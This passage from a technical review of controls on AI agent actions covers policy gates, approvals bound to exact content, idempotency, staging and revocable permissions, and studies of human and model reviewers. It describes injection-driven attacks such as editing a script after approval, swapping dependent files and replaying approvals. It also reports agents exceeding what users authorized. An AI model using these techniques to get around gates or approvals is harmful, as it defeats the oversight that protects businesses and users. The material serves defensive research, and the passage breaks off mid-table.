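Progent's policy can still change as the agent works. A model drafts it from the user's task and proposes updates when the agent learns something new. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then checks whether the update would permit any call that the old policy blocked. If so, the update needs approval, so an injected instruction cannot silently give the agent more access. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically.

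With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Singh and Srinivasa report that when there was no attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. In these runs, every expansion of the policy was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as one that leads a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

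### Permitted but not requested

An agent's permissions can allow an action the user never wanted. Oracle gives the example of a user who asks an agent, "Show me this month's sales report." The user's account may also have permission to delete the report, but the user did not ask for that.

Oracle's prototype fixes the scope of the request at the start, then checks each action independently against the request and against company policy. For example, the agent can read the sales report, but it can't delete it, because that is outside the request, or open another team's private report, because company policy forbids it. If one check is too loose, the other may still stop the action. Oracle gives no measurements of how well this works.

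The comparison requires a person or program to turn the request into conditions that code can test. "Show me the report" is easy to translate, but "Sort out this customer's complaint" leaves open whether the agent should refund, replace or apologize. Users also make mistakes. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, point out that if a user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, deleting it is within the request.

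### What one command gate could not detect

Jing's gate judges actions, not intentions. It comes from a larger architecture that Jing had already evaluated on Windows. The October 2026 study moved the gate to Linux, where it checks commands before they run. The gate receives a structured description of each command, including the operation, the affected files, the part of the disk they are in and the identity of the program. It decided all 61 cases in a fixed test table correctly, in two rounds.

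An author can write rules that happen to fit a test table, so Jing also measured how much the tests would miss. Jing made 50 changes to the gate's rules, one at a time, and checked whether any test result changed. The tests caught 46 of the changes. Three of the four they missed revealed missing test cases, such as a file declared through a link to another location. Detecting the fourth depended on which files were on the disk, and deleting one decoy file raised the total caught to 47.

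The shop could test its refund gate the same way. If a programmer removes the one-refund-per-order rule and every test still passes, the tests never covered that rule.

Jing also ran 65 test scripts with and without the gate. Without it, 25 scripts had effects that the policy forbids; with it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. AppArmor, a Linux access control system, failed to prevent 8 of the 25 effects when it applied the same policy.

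The gate only has information about files, so it doesn't detect what a command does over a network. It also evaluates each command in a sequence separately, so if one command changes where the computer looks for programs, the gate doesn't account for that change when it evaluates the next.

The same rule can protect different things on different operating systems. Windows ignores capitalization in the names of certain settings, but Linux treats each spelling as a different name. Jing found that a rule copied unchanged from Windows protected a different location on Linux. Jing alone wrote the rules, the test cases and the deliberate defects, and acknowledges that they may share blind spots.

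### Who writes the policy

People can write the rules by hand, but someone has to maintain each one. *NOMOS* notes that this moves the bottleneck from the model to the policy engineer. AWS accepts rules in plain English because, as Brooker says, most people don't want to learn Cedar.

NOMOS compiles a company's existing policy documents into rules, checks the rules in advance, and then applies them in microseconds without using a model. But companies write these documents for employees, who use judgment where the text is unclear. If a policy allows returns "within 30 days" without specifying whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, an employee can ask, while the gate will apply whichever reading was compiled into its rules.

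A general-purpose assistant needs a different policy for each task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money, which an agent should use when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week," but not when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. A fixed policy would either block the refund or let the agent send money while summarizing the inbox, which would allow theft.

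Google's Sapien has a model draft a policy for each request. The model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so injected text in an email or web page can't influence it. For the refund, the policy first requires the agent to list recent transactions. It then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the past week's list. Nobody could have written those details in advance, so the rule takes them from the result of the earlier call.

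When a request depends on an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and drafts the missing part after the agent has fetched the page. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence that part of the policy. The policy can also call a model to answer yes-or-no questions that code cannot, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. A wrong yes cannot permit anything that the surrounding rules forbid.

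In October 2026, Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already had full control of the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien blocked 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, while a simple list of permitted tools blocked 83–87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that use the same tools as the task, Sapien blocked 65% of 212 attacks, while the list blocked 32%. These figures aren't comparable with Progent's 1.0%, because in Progent's tests the model could also resist the attack.

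More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent had written into a file or message. The pull request posed the same problem. On Toolathlon, the other 16% got through because the drafted policy was looser than necessary. For example, it might name a code repository but not the file the agent could change.

Proofs can help people review a drafted policy. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, lets the policy's author state a requirement, such as no network access after the agent reads a sensitive file, and prove that the policy always meets it. A reviewer can then focus on whether the requirement is right instead of searching every rule for a gap.

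### When rules are too strict

Depending on the model, Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel," as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury." Drafting the policy also took time. The average AgentDojo task took 66–144 seconds with Sapien and 12–62 seconds without it.

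The effect of a refusal depends on whether the agent has another way to do the task. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare but usually blocked the one change the task required. Of the 20 tasks with a refusal, 11 failed.

More precise rules can be less restrictive. In one test, the model that drafted the list of permitted tools left out email because the agent might leak data. The agent then failed the task, which included replying to a message. Sapien made the reply possible by allowing email only to the message's sender.

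Jing found that blocking every "ask" decision as well as every "deny" stopped all eight harmless scripts and prevented no further harm. The gate had returned "ask" for comments and other standard text around the real commands, and removing that text solved the problem.

Relaxing a strict rule can remove protection that nobody planned. Jing's gate referred a command to a person whenever it could not recognize a file target. When Jing exempted some commands that seemed only to display text, the gate allowed a deletion whose target it had failed to recognize. The original rule had caught such failures, and Jing had to add another condition to stop them again.

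The shop's daily limit of $1,000 could also be too strict. If a faulty batch of kettles leads 60 customers to make valid claims of $40 each, the shop owes $2,400, but the gate reaches its limit after 25 refunds. Raising the limit to $2,400 would let a misled agent pay out that much on any day. The shop could instead set the gate to return "ask" once refunds reach $1,000, so that an employee who knows about the faulty batch can approve the rest.

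## Keeping the executed action the same as the approved one

A gate may refer a refund to an employee at 10:00, and the executor might not pay it until 11:30. In the meantime, the request, the files it depends on or the order can change. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition and later acts as if it still holds, although it has changed.

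### A script that changes after approval

Suppose the shop has a second agent that writes scripts to change prices. The executor runs a script only after an employee has read and approved it.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent writes reprice.py, which cuts the price of one kettle by 5%, and asks to run it |
| 14:10 | An employee reads the script and approves it, and the gate records an approval for "reprice.py" |
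| 14:20 | The agent edits the script, perhaps because of injected text, so that it cuts every price by 50% |
| 14:30 | The executor finds the approval for "reprice.py" and runs the file |

Nobody forged anything, and the executor followed its rules. The approval covered a file name, and the name had not changed.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the file's exact bytes. When the employee approves the script, the gate records the script's hash, which changes if any byte changes. The executor computes the hash again before running the file and refuses to run it if the hashes differ. Jing (2026) adopted this design in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* after an earlier version let a swapped script run because it compared only the agent's description of its intended action. Adding the executor's check raised the share of blocked attacks on approved actions from 61% to 90%.

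The file could still change between the second hash and the run, so the executor has to run the same content it checked, as Hossen (2026) points out in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*. For example, it can copy the script to a folder the agent cannot write to, hash the copy and run it.

### The other files a script reads

If reprice.py takes its discounts from a separate file, the agent can change the discounts without editing the script. Hossen built a small gate to demonstrate this. The approved file started a script, which read a list of permissions from a third file. After the approval, Hossen added administrator rights to that list. The gate ran the command with the new rights when it hashed only the approved file, but blocked it when it hashed all three files.

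The same situation arises in ordinary work, without an attacker. Hossen examined 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) in 20 public code repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the approved run would read, and 296 of those (55%) left the approved file itself unchanged. One repository supplied 130 of the 296, and without it the share is 44%.

The simplest solution is to approve a snapshot of the whole repository and run exactly that snapshot. Any later edit, even a spelling correction in the documentation, then ends the approval. An approval covering only the files the run reads would have needed renewing after about one commit in ten. A standing rule such as "always allow this command" covers no file contents, so it stays in force however the files change.

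The narrower approval requires a complete list of files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce hashes covering everything a run depended on. They computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 runs, but for one cloud deployment they chose five different sets of files. Two of those runs left out every file describing the systems to be created. Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the hash itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs. Similarly, when a person approves a build file in *L3M*, the system also hashes the files it names and the scripts it calls. These hashes don't cover what a program downloads while running, which needs separate controls.

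### Approving a target and its arguments

A refund has no script to hash, so the approval has to cover the operation, the target and every argument in the request. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) use European payment rules as their model in *Approve What, Exactly?*. Under those rules, the code a customer enters to approve a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

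Their gateway puts each request in a standard form, hashes it and stores it. The agent gets only an approval number. Once a person approves the request, the gateway executes its stored copy, so the agent can't change the amount later. If the agent sends different arguments along with the number, nothing runs.

An agent that works through web pages needs a further check, because a page can alter a hidden field after the person has clicked "approve". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system that records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request at the moment of sending, and stops if they differ.

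Many widely used agent frameworks don't ensure by default that the executed action matches the approved one. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in eight approval mechanisms. Three executed only what the person had approved, and a fourth did too, provided nobody could alter its stored data. The other four allowed the action to change between approval and execution. Two of those, LangGraph and Agno, execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. Developers can add the missing checks themselves.

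### One approval, one execution

An unchanged request can still do harm if the executor carries it out twice. If an employee approves a $40 refund and the agent submits the approval twice, the shop pays $80. Each approval therefore needs a unique number, an expiry time and a mark showing whether it has been used. The executor must check and set the mark in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, the executor could carry out both before marking the approval as used.

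Where the mark is stored also matters. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, the framework kept the mark in the run's saved state. Restoring an earlier state made the approval valid again, and the action ran twice. Jing has the executor itself record the use, so a failure in a later bookkeeping step can't leave the approval reusable.

### When the order changes but the request does not

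Suppose an employee approves a refund at 11:00, and a colleague ships the customer a replacement kettle at 11:15. At 11:30 the request is unchanged, so its hash still matches, but the shop no longer owes the money. Similarly, an account holding $500 can cover a $300 payment or a $400 payment, but not both, even if the gate approved each one when the balance was sufficient.

The gate's decision depends on the request, the state and the history, so the executor must trigger a new policy check against current records just before it acts. If something the employee relied on has changed, the request should go back to the employee.

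Even this second check leaves a short gap before the write unless the system that holds the data checks and writes in one step. A database can mark an order as refunded only if it isn't already marked. A Git server can accept a push only if the branch still points to the version the agent started from. If a payment company offers no such condition, the executor can first mark the order "refund in progress" in the shop's own database, which blocks any other request on that order.

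In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the problem in agents that call tools directly, using 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. In one set of tools, combining the two calls into a single tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Together with rewritten prompts and a monitor, this reduced the share of runs with such a weakness from 12% to 8%. The monitor detected at most a quarter of the risky sequences. A shorter gap makes an accidental clash less likely, but the combined tool still needs a conditional write to rule one out.

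*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, found only two papers on keeping the executed action the same as the approved one. One of them reported that ten open-source browser agents can fail to do this, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

Several agents working at once can also invalidate each other's checks. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four agents tried to cancel or amend the same orders. Locking an order only during each tool call did not help, because other agents could change it while the first agent planned its next step. Runs averaged 4.9 conflicting changes. The Atomix system instead records what each agent has read and cancels a write if that information has since changed, and it had no conflicts in 100 runs. Locking the order for the whole task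 also prevented conflicts, but agents then had to wait for one another.

### Retrying without paying twice

If the connection drops after the executor sends a refund, it cannot determine whether the money has moved. Retrying might pay the customer twice, and not retrying might leave the customer unpaid.

An idempotency key is a label that identifies repeats of the same request. If the payment company receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result instead of making another payment. The executor should create the key and save it before sending the request, so that it can reuse the key if it crashes and has to retry. If the agent chose the keys, a confused or misled agent could attach a new one to each retry and cause duplicate payments. The approval's unique number is a convenient key, because one approval should produce one payment.

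The receiving service has to support idempotency keys. L3M records every action before starting it, but a crash can still happen after the action takes effect and before L3M records the result. Only the outside service's records can then show whether the action took effect. If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, the executor should look up whether the refund exists, and ask a person if it can't find out.

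### Staging, commit and compensation

Some tasks need several writes to succeed together. To replace a kettle, the shop reserves one from stock, books a courier and emails the customer. If the booking fails, the kettle stays reserved and the shop may already have told the customer it is coming. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies a database technique in which the task's changes become final only if all its conditions hold. Otherwise, the system reverses the changes or compensates for them.

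One way to keep the executed action the same as the approved one is to stage changes before committing them. In *Cordon*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), an agent's file changes go into a private copy and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, the system checks everything together, records what it is about to do, and then makes the changes. GitHub's buffer also stages writes, but it doesn't make them succeed or fail together.

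Cordon uses its written record to recover from a crash. If no command had started, the system discards the task. If a command may have run partway, a person has to review it. If the system was about to commit, it compares the record with the staged files, then either finishes the commit or rolls it back. It does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

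Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows whose steps looked acceptable individually but did harm together, such as summarizing a log that contained a password and posting the summary. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit, while controls modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon looks for, so the result shows what step-by-step checks can miss but doesn't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

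The compiler check in LACUNA, by Zhao and colleagues, prevents partial changes only when the compiler can detect an error in the agent's program. It would not help if a network failure stopped a valid program halfway.

When the agent needs a real result before it can continue, such as a courier's booking number, the system has to act immediately and, if a later step fails, compensate by cancelling the booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each tool call and runs a matching reverse action after a failure. If a tool has no matching reverse action, the software treats the tool as read-only. This is reasonable for a search tool, but if a developer forgets to define a reverse action for a booking tool, the booking stays in place. L3M has the safer default of treating unknown kinds of action as irreversible.

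Compensation is also limited because some actions cannot be reversed and other agents may already have acted on the change, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list could not get it back through the assistant.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured both recovery from failures and prevention of unwanted sends. In the recovery test, they gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing across 30 customer service tasks. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without duplicate or leftover changes, while six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which replays a task from saved checkpoints, completed 53%, and the difference between it and Atomix could be due to chance.

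The difference between those two methods was clearer with email. In 500 trials, a task tried to send an email and then failed or was cancelled. Atomix sent none of these emails because it held each one until the task was final. Checkpoint replay sent 200, and compensation alone sent 400, since a sent email can't be taken back. All the methods delivered the 500 emails they were supposed to send.

### What each kind of write requires

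Mohammadi and colleagues classify writes by whether the system can delay them and whether it can reverse them. Applied to the shop, their classes look like this:

| Kind of write | Example | What the executor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait | A new price list prepared overnight | A staged copy, which it discards if the task fails |
| Can be reversed | A price changed on the live site | The old price, and a check that nobody has changed it again before restoring it |
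| Can be reversed at a cost | A courier booking with a cancellation fee | A tested way to cancel, and a record of any cost that remains |
| Cannot be reversed | An email, or a refund the customer has received | Completed checks, current records and protection against repeats |

Someone has to classify each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. The classification is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and an unclassified tool should count as irreversible.

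By default, L3M runs an action without review if it can undo the action or if the agent's permissions limit where the action can reach. A push to an approved repository therefore needs no review, even though L3M can't undo it. This rule saves reviewers' time, but limiting where an action can reach doesn't replace being able to undo it. If the shop adopted the rule, an agent allowed to email only existing customers could send all of them a false recall notice without anyone reading it first.

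Irreversible writes should come after every other step that might fail. If a task has two of them, the first may succeed and the second fail, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that no software layered on top of two independent services can prevent this. The shop should still choose the less harmful order, paying the refund first and sending the confirmation only after the payment company has confirmed the payment.

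### Permissions that outlive their task

An agent may need a permission for one step but keep it for the rest of the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that withdraws such permissions when the step ends.

In one example, a coding agent adds a timeout setting to one file and briefly has to edit a second. It starts with access to the first file and its test. A written contract lets it request the second file but never the packaging notes. When the agent makes the request, Portico issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, for the listed operations and until the step ends. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the tools it offers the agent and rejects any later attempt to use it. Only a trusted event, such as a test that Portico ran itself or a person's decision, can end or renew the permission, so the agent can't do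 either by stating that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten test runs. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, Portico always refused and the other version always allowed it. Portico also blocked all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, while the other version allowed them all. Six tests with a live model, covering files, Git and network connections, had the same result. The agent was told to reuse the old permission in those tests, so they show that withdrawal works but don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

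Withdrawing permissions reduced the number of runs completed. On a set of coding tasks that often required temporary access, Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. About 8% of the allowlist's runs went outside the task's limits, while none of Portico's did. In further tests on real software projects, Portico completed 42 of 42 runs without withdrawal and 31 with it. Some contracts ended a permission too early and provided no trusted way to renew it.

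Withdrawing a permission also creates a time-of-check problem. If Portico permits a call and the permission ends before the call takes effect, the call may still go through. Portico's tests avoided this because they handled one request at a time. A system that runs calls in parallel would have to check the handle again immediately before each write.

The shop would face the same choice with its batch of faulty kettles. An employee who lets refunds exceed the daily limit could restrict that permission to the 60 affected orders and have it end when the last claim is settled. If the permission instead expired at midnight, it might end too soon for some customers, and until then a misled agent could use it to refund other orders.

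### The same gaps under direct permissions

With direct permissions, no component outside the agent checks a refund payment against the current records, even if a colleague ships a replacement while the agent is deciding. If the payment times out, the model decides whether to retry and whether to reuse the idempotency key. A developer can add an approval step, but in most of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited, the approval code runs in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who controls that process could also supply the approval.

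The target system can close some of these gaps. A payment company can reject a refund that exceeds what remains of the original payment, and a Git server can reject a push based on an outdated branch. But the payment company doesn't know that the employee approved $40, so if the customer paid $400 for several items, the company will accept a $400 refund from anyone who holds the key.

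## Sending requests to a person or another model

When no rule in the shop's policy covers a refund request, the policy returns "ask", and the gate sends the request to an employee. For example, a customer might miss the 30-day return period because she was in hospital and ask for her money back on day 34.

### What stays fixed and what does not

The routing is still deterministic, because the same request, state and history always produce "ask", but the answer can vary whether it comes from a person or a model. Two employees may disagree about the hospital case, and one employee may decide it differently at the end of a long shift.

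Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and classed prompting the user as deterministic enforcement. That is a fair description of the software, which applies the user's answer exactly. But the shop can work out its losses in advance only for requests that the gate decides alone. For referred requests, the expected loss is:

expected loss = m × h × q

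Here m is the number of unjustified requests that reach the reviewer, h is the loss from approving one, and q is the share that the reviewer approves. If a misled agent sends 20 unjustified requests for $300 each and the employee approves a quarter of them, the shop loses $1,500. If the employee approves all of them, the shop loses $6,000.

A reviewer can sometimes edit a request as well as approve or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change a request's details before it runs. For example, an employee could reduce a $300 refund to $40. The gate should then check the edited request, because the employee could have mistyped the amount.

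### Three figures from Anthropic

Anthropic has published three figures about Claude Code that often appear together, although they measure different things.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users approved about 93% of permission prompts | Users' answers in Claude Code | How many of the approved actions were harmful |
| The sandbox cut prompts by 84% | Prompts during Anthropic's own use of Claude Code | Whether the sandbox also reduced harm |
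| The automatic reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions | 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorized | How well it catches other kinds of harmful action |

The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The other two appear in Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude, where the company uses the 93% figure to argue that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them (approval fatigue).

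A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 70 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves 93%. Someone who refuses 70 prompts at random has the same approval rate but lets about 65 harmful ones through. If only ten prompts were harmful, the perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often, so some may be watching the agent's work instead of reviewing each prompt.

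Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so q in the formula was 86.4%.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic reviewer when it published the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

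The same article gives a newer approval rate of 97% for individual prompts, whereas users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some users may prefer another way to write the program, but the difference suggests that people will object when they have something substantial to judge.

### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited participants for five weeks in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast and otherwise unreliable ones.

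The survey asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each individual type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services.

Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people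 had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more.

These habits are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Wu and colleagues do not treat quick approval as a mistake, because it can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk command.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so many people pay more attention when the risk is higher.

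A person may approve an agent's action without paying attention to it. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described approving actions and repeatedly asking for fixes while checking only whether the final result worked.

### Fewer requests

Sending every action to a human reviewer can be less safe than sending only some, because reviewers may tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

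An experiment shows that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. It saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

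Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions to be made when the agent tried to act. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in that group. Yan added some people to the group without random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, the result is a reason not to use "ask" to put off writing a rule. The UT Austin course slides call a prompt that people click without reading "configuration debt" and advise fixing the rule instead of the habit.

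### A plain statement of the effect

Many approval prompts show the reviewer a command but not its consequences. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products consist of a raw command on a single line. Of 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 partly to such prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

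*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to provide better information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt shows no sign of a problem.

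Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% |

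Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step only organized that information and may have made no difference, since its estimated effect ranged from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Decisions also took longer with better information, with the median rising from 16 seconds for the short description to 33 seconds for the last display. This is another reason to refer few requests.

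For the refund agent, a useful prompt would read: "Pay $40 for order 1182. We shipped this customer a replacement kettle yesterday." The gate should write that text from the shop's records. Zed shows users the extra privileges an agent requests and a reason for the request. The list of privileges is safer to rely on, because a misled agent can give a misleading reason.

### A reviewer who can judge it

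A reviewer needs to know enough to judge the request, however clearly it is worded. Anthropic considered approval prompts workable in Claude Code only because most of its users are developers who can read a deletion command. In the shop, someone who knows the products should decide whether a photo shows shipping damage.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should not benefit from the approval. An employee whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly has a reason to approve every refund. The paper also suggests planting known errors to check whether reviewers notice them. The shop could measure its own q by adding an invalid claim to the queue each week, with the executor set never to pay it.

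### When nobody answers

The system should refuse a request that gets no answer. Michael and Roesner list this as "failing closed" among the established principles of permission systems. If the default were approval, the shop would pay every referred refund that arrived overnight and went unread.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, if the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running without an interface for asking a person, the process ends.

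Refusing by default also hurts customers with valid claims when the shop is short of staff. The shop could let a request lapse after 24 hours, tell the customer, and allow a new one. It could also alert employees after the first few hours so that they have a chance to answer before the request lapses.

### Standing approvals

An "always allow" button lets a tired user approve every later request of the same kind with one click. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that such approvals silently widen what the system trusts. NVIDIA's red team rejects them for actions that would breach a sandbox, writing that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control."

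Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad.

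Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If employees keep approving the same kind of refund, the shop should write a policy rule for it. Unlike an "always allow" click, the rule can cap the refund amount and the number of refunds per day, and the shop can test it before it takes effect.

### Designs with and without exceptions

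How much damage a wrong approval can do depends on what the approver can permit. Claude Code's outer process can exempt a command from the sandbox, so a developer can approve a blocked action without stopping the task. But the sandbox boundary then holds only as long as nobody approves the wrong exception.

The original Claude Cowork, built for people who might not be able to judge an exception, had no such process. An injected instruction could persuade the agent, and even the user, without opening the boundary. Users made their decisions in advance, by choosing which folder to share and which outside services to connect. If a task needed anything else, the user had to change those choices.

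Other designs combine the two approaches. Zed's agent can request most extra privileges, but it can't request write access to Git's records. The shop could likewise let an employee approve a late refund, but let nobody approve sending money to a card other than the one used to pay. The gate would return "deny" for such a request, so it would never reach an employee who might approve it by mistake.

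### A model as the reviewer

A model reviewer is probabilistic, so it catches some harmful actions and misses others. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing the project. A model then judges most of the others. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its request.

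Anthropic found that the reviewer model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of the 52 overeager ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history.

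In the experiment with planted commands, the model blocked 89%, far more than the testers did. Testers refused only six of the commands that the model allowed, and both allowed 110. Having an inattentive person review the commands the model allowed would therefore have achieved very little. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

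In the shop, a model could sort referred requests or flag suspicious ones, but it can't replace the fixed limits on amounts.

### Requests that merit a person

Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. When an agent's requests pass through a gate, a request should go to a person if it is irreversible, rare and beyond what a rule can express.

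| Request | Can the shop reverse it? | How often? | Can a rule decide it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 refund on an eligible order | No | Daily | Yes | The gate |
| A small price change on the website | Yes | Daily | Yes | The gate, with a later check by an employee |
| A refund to a different card | No | Rarely | Yes, by forbidding it | The gate |
| A late refund after a hospital stay | No | Rarely | No | An employee |
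| A recall notice to every customer | No | Very rarely | No | Someone who knows the fault |

The hardest requests are frequent, irreversible and impossible to decide by a fixed rule. If 300 customers a day send a shop photos of damaged goods to claim refunds, one employee cannot examine each photo closely. The shop can hire more reviewers, or let the agent judge small claims under a daily cap and accept some wrong payments. If it can afford neither, it should not offer refunds based on photos.

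## Measured results for direct execution, rule gates and sandboxes

Few researchers have tested direct execution, a gate and a sandbox on the same cases. Jing did in September 2026, in the study that also tested approvals tied to a script's exact bytes.

### Jing's benchmark

Jing put a planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor between an agent and a Windows computer. The planner drafts actions as command text or typed requests, the gate applies a 17-rule policy, and the auditor reviews the log.

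The adversary is the agent itself, which may have a harmful goal or be under an attacker's control. It can disguise commands, change a script after approval and reuse old approvals, but it can't alter the gate, the policy or the log. The benchmark has 313 cases:

| Group | Cases | What the cases test |
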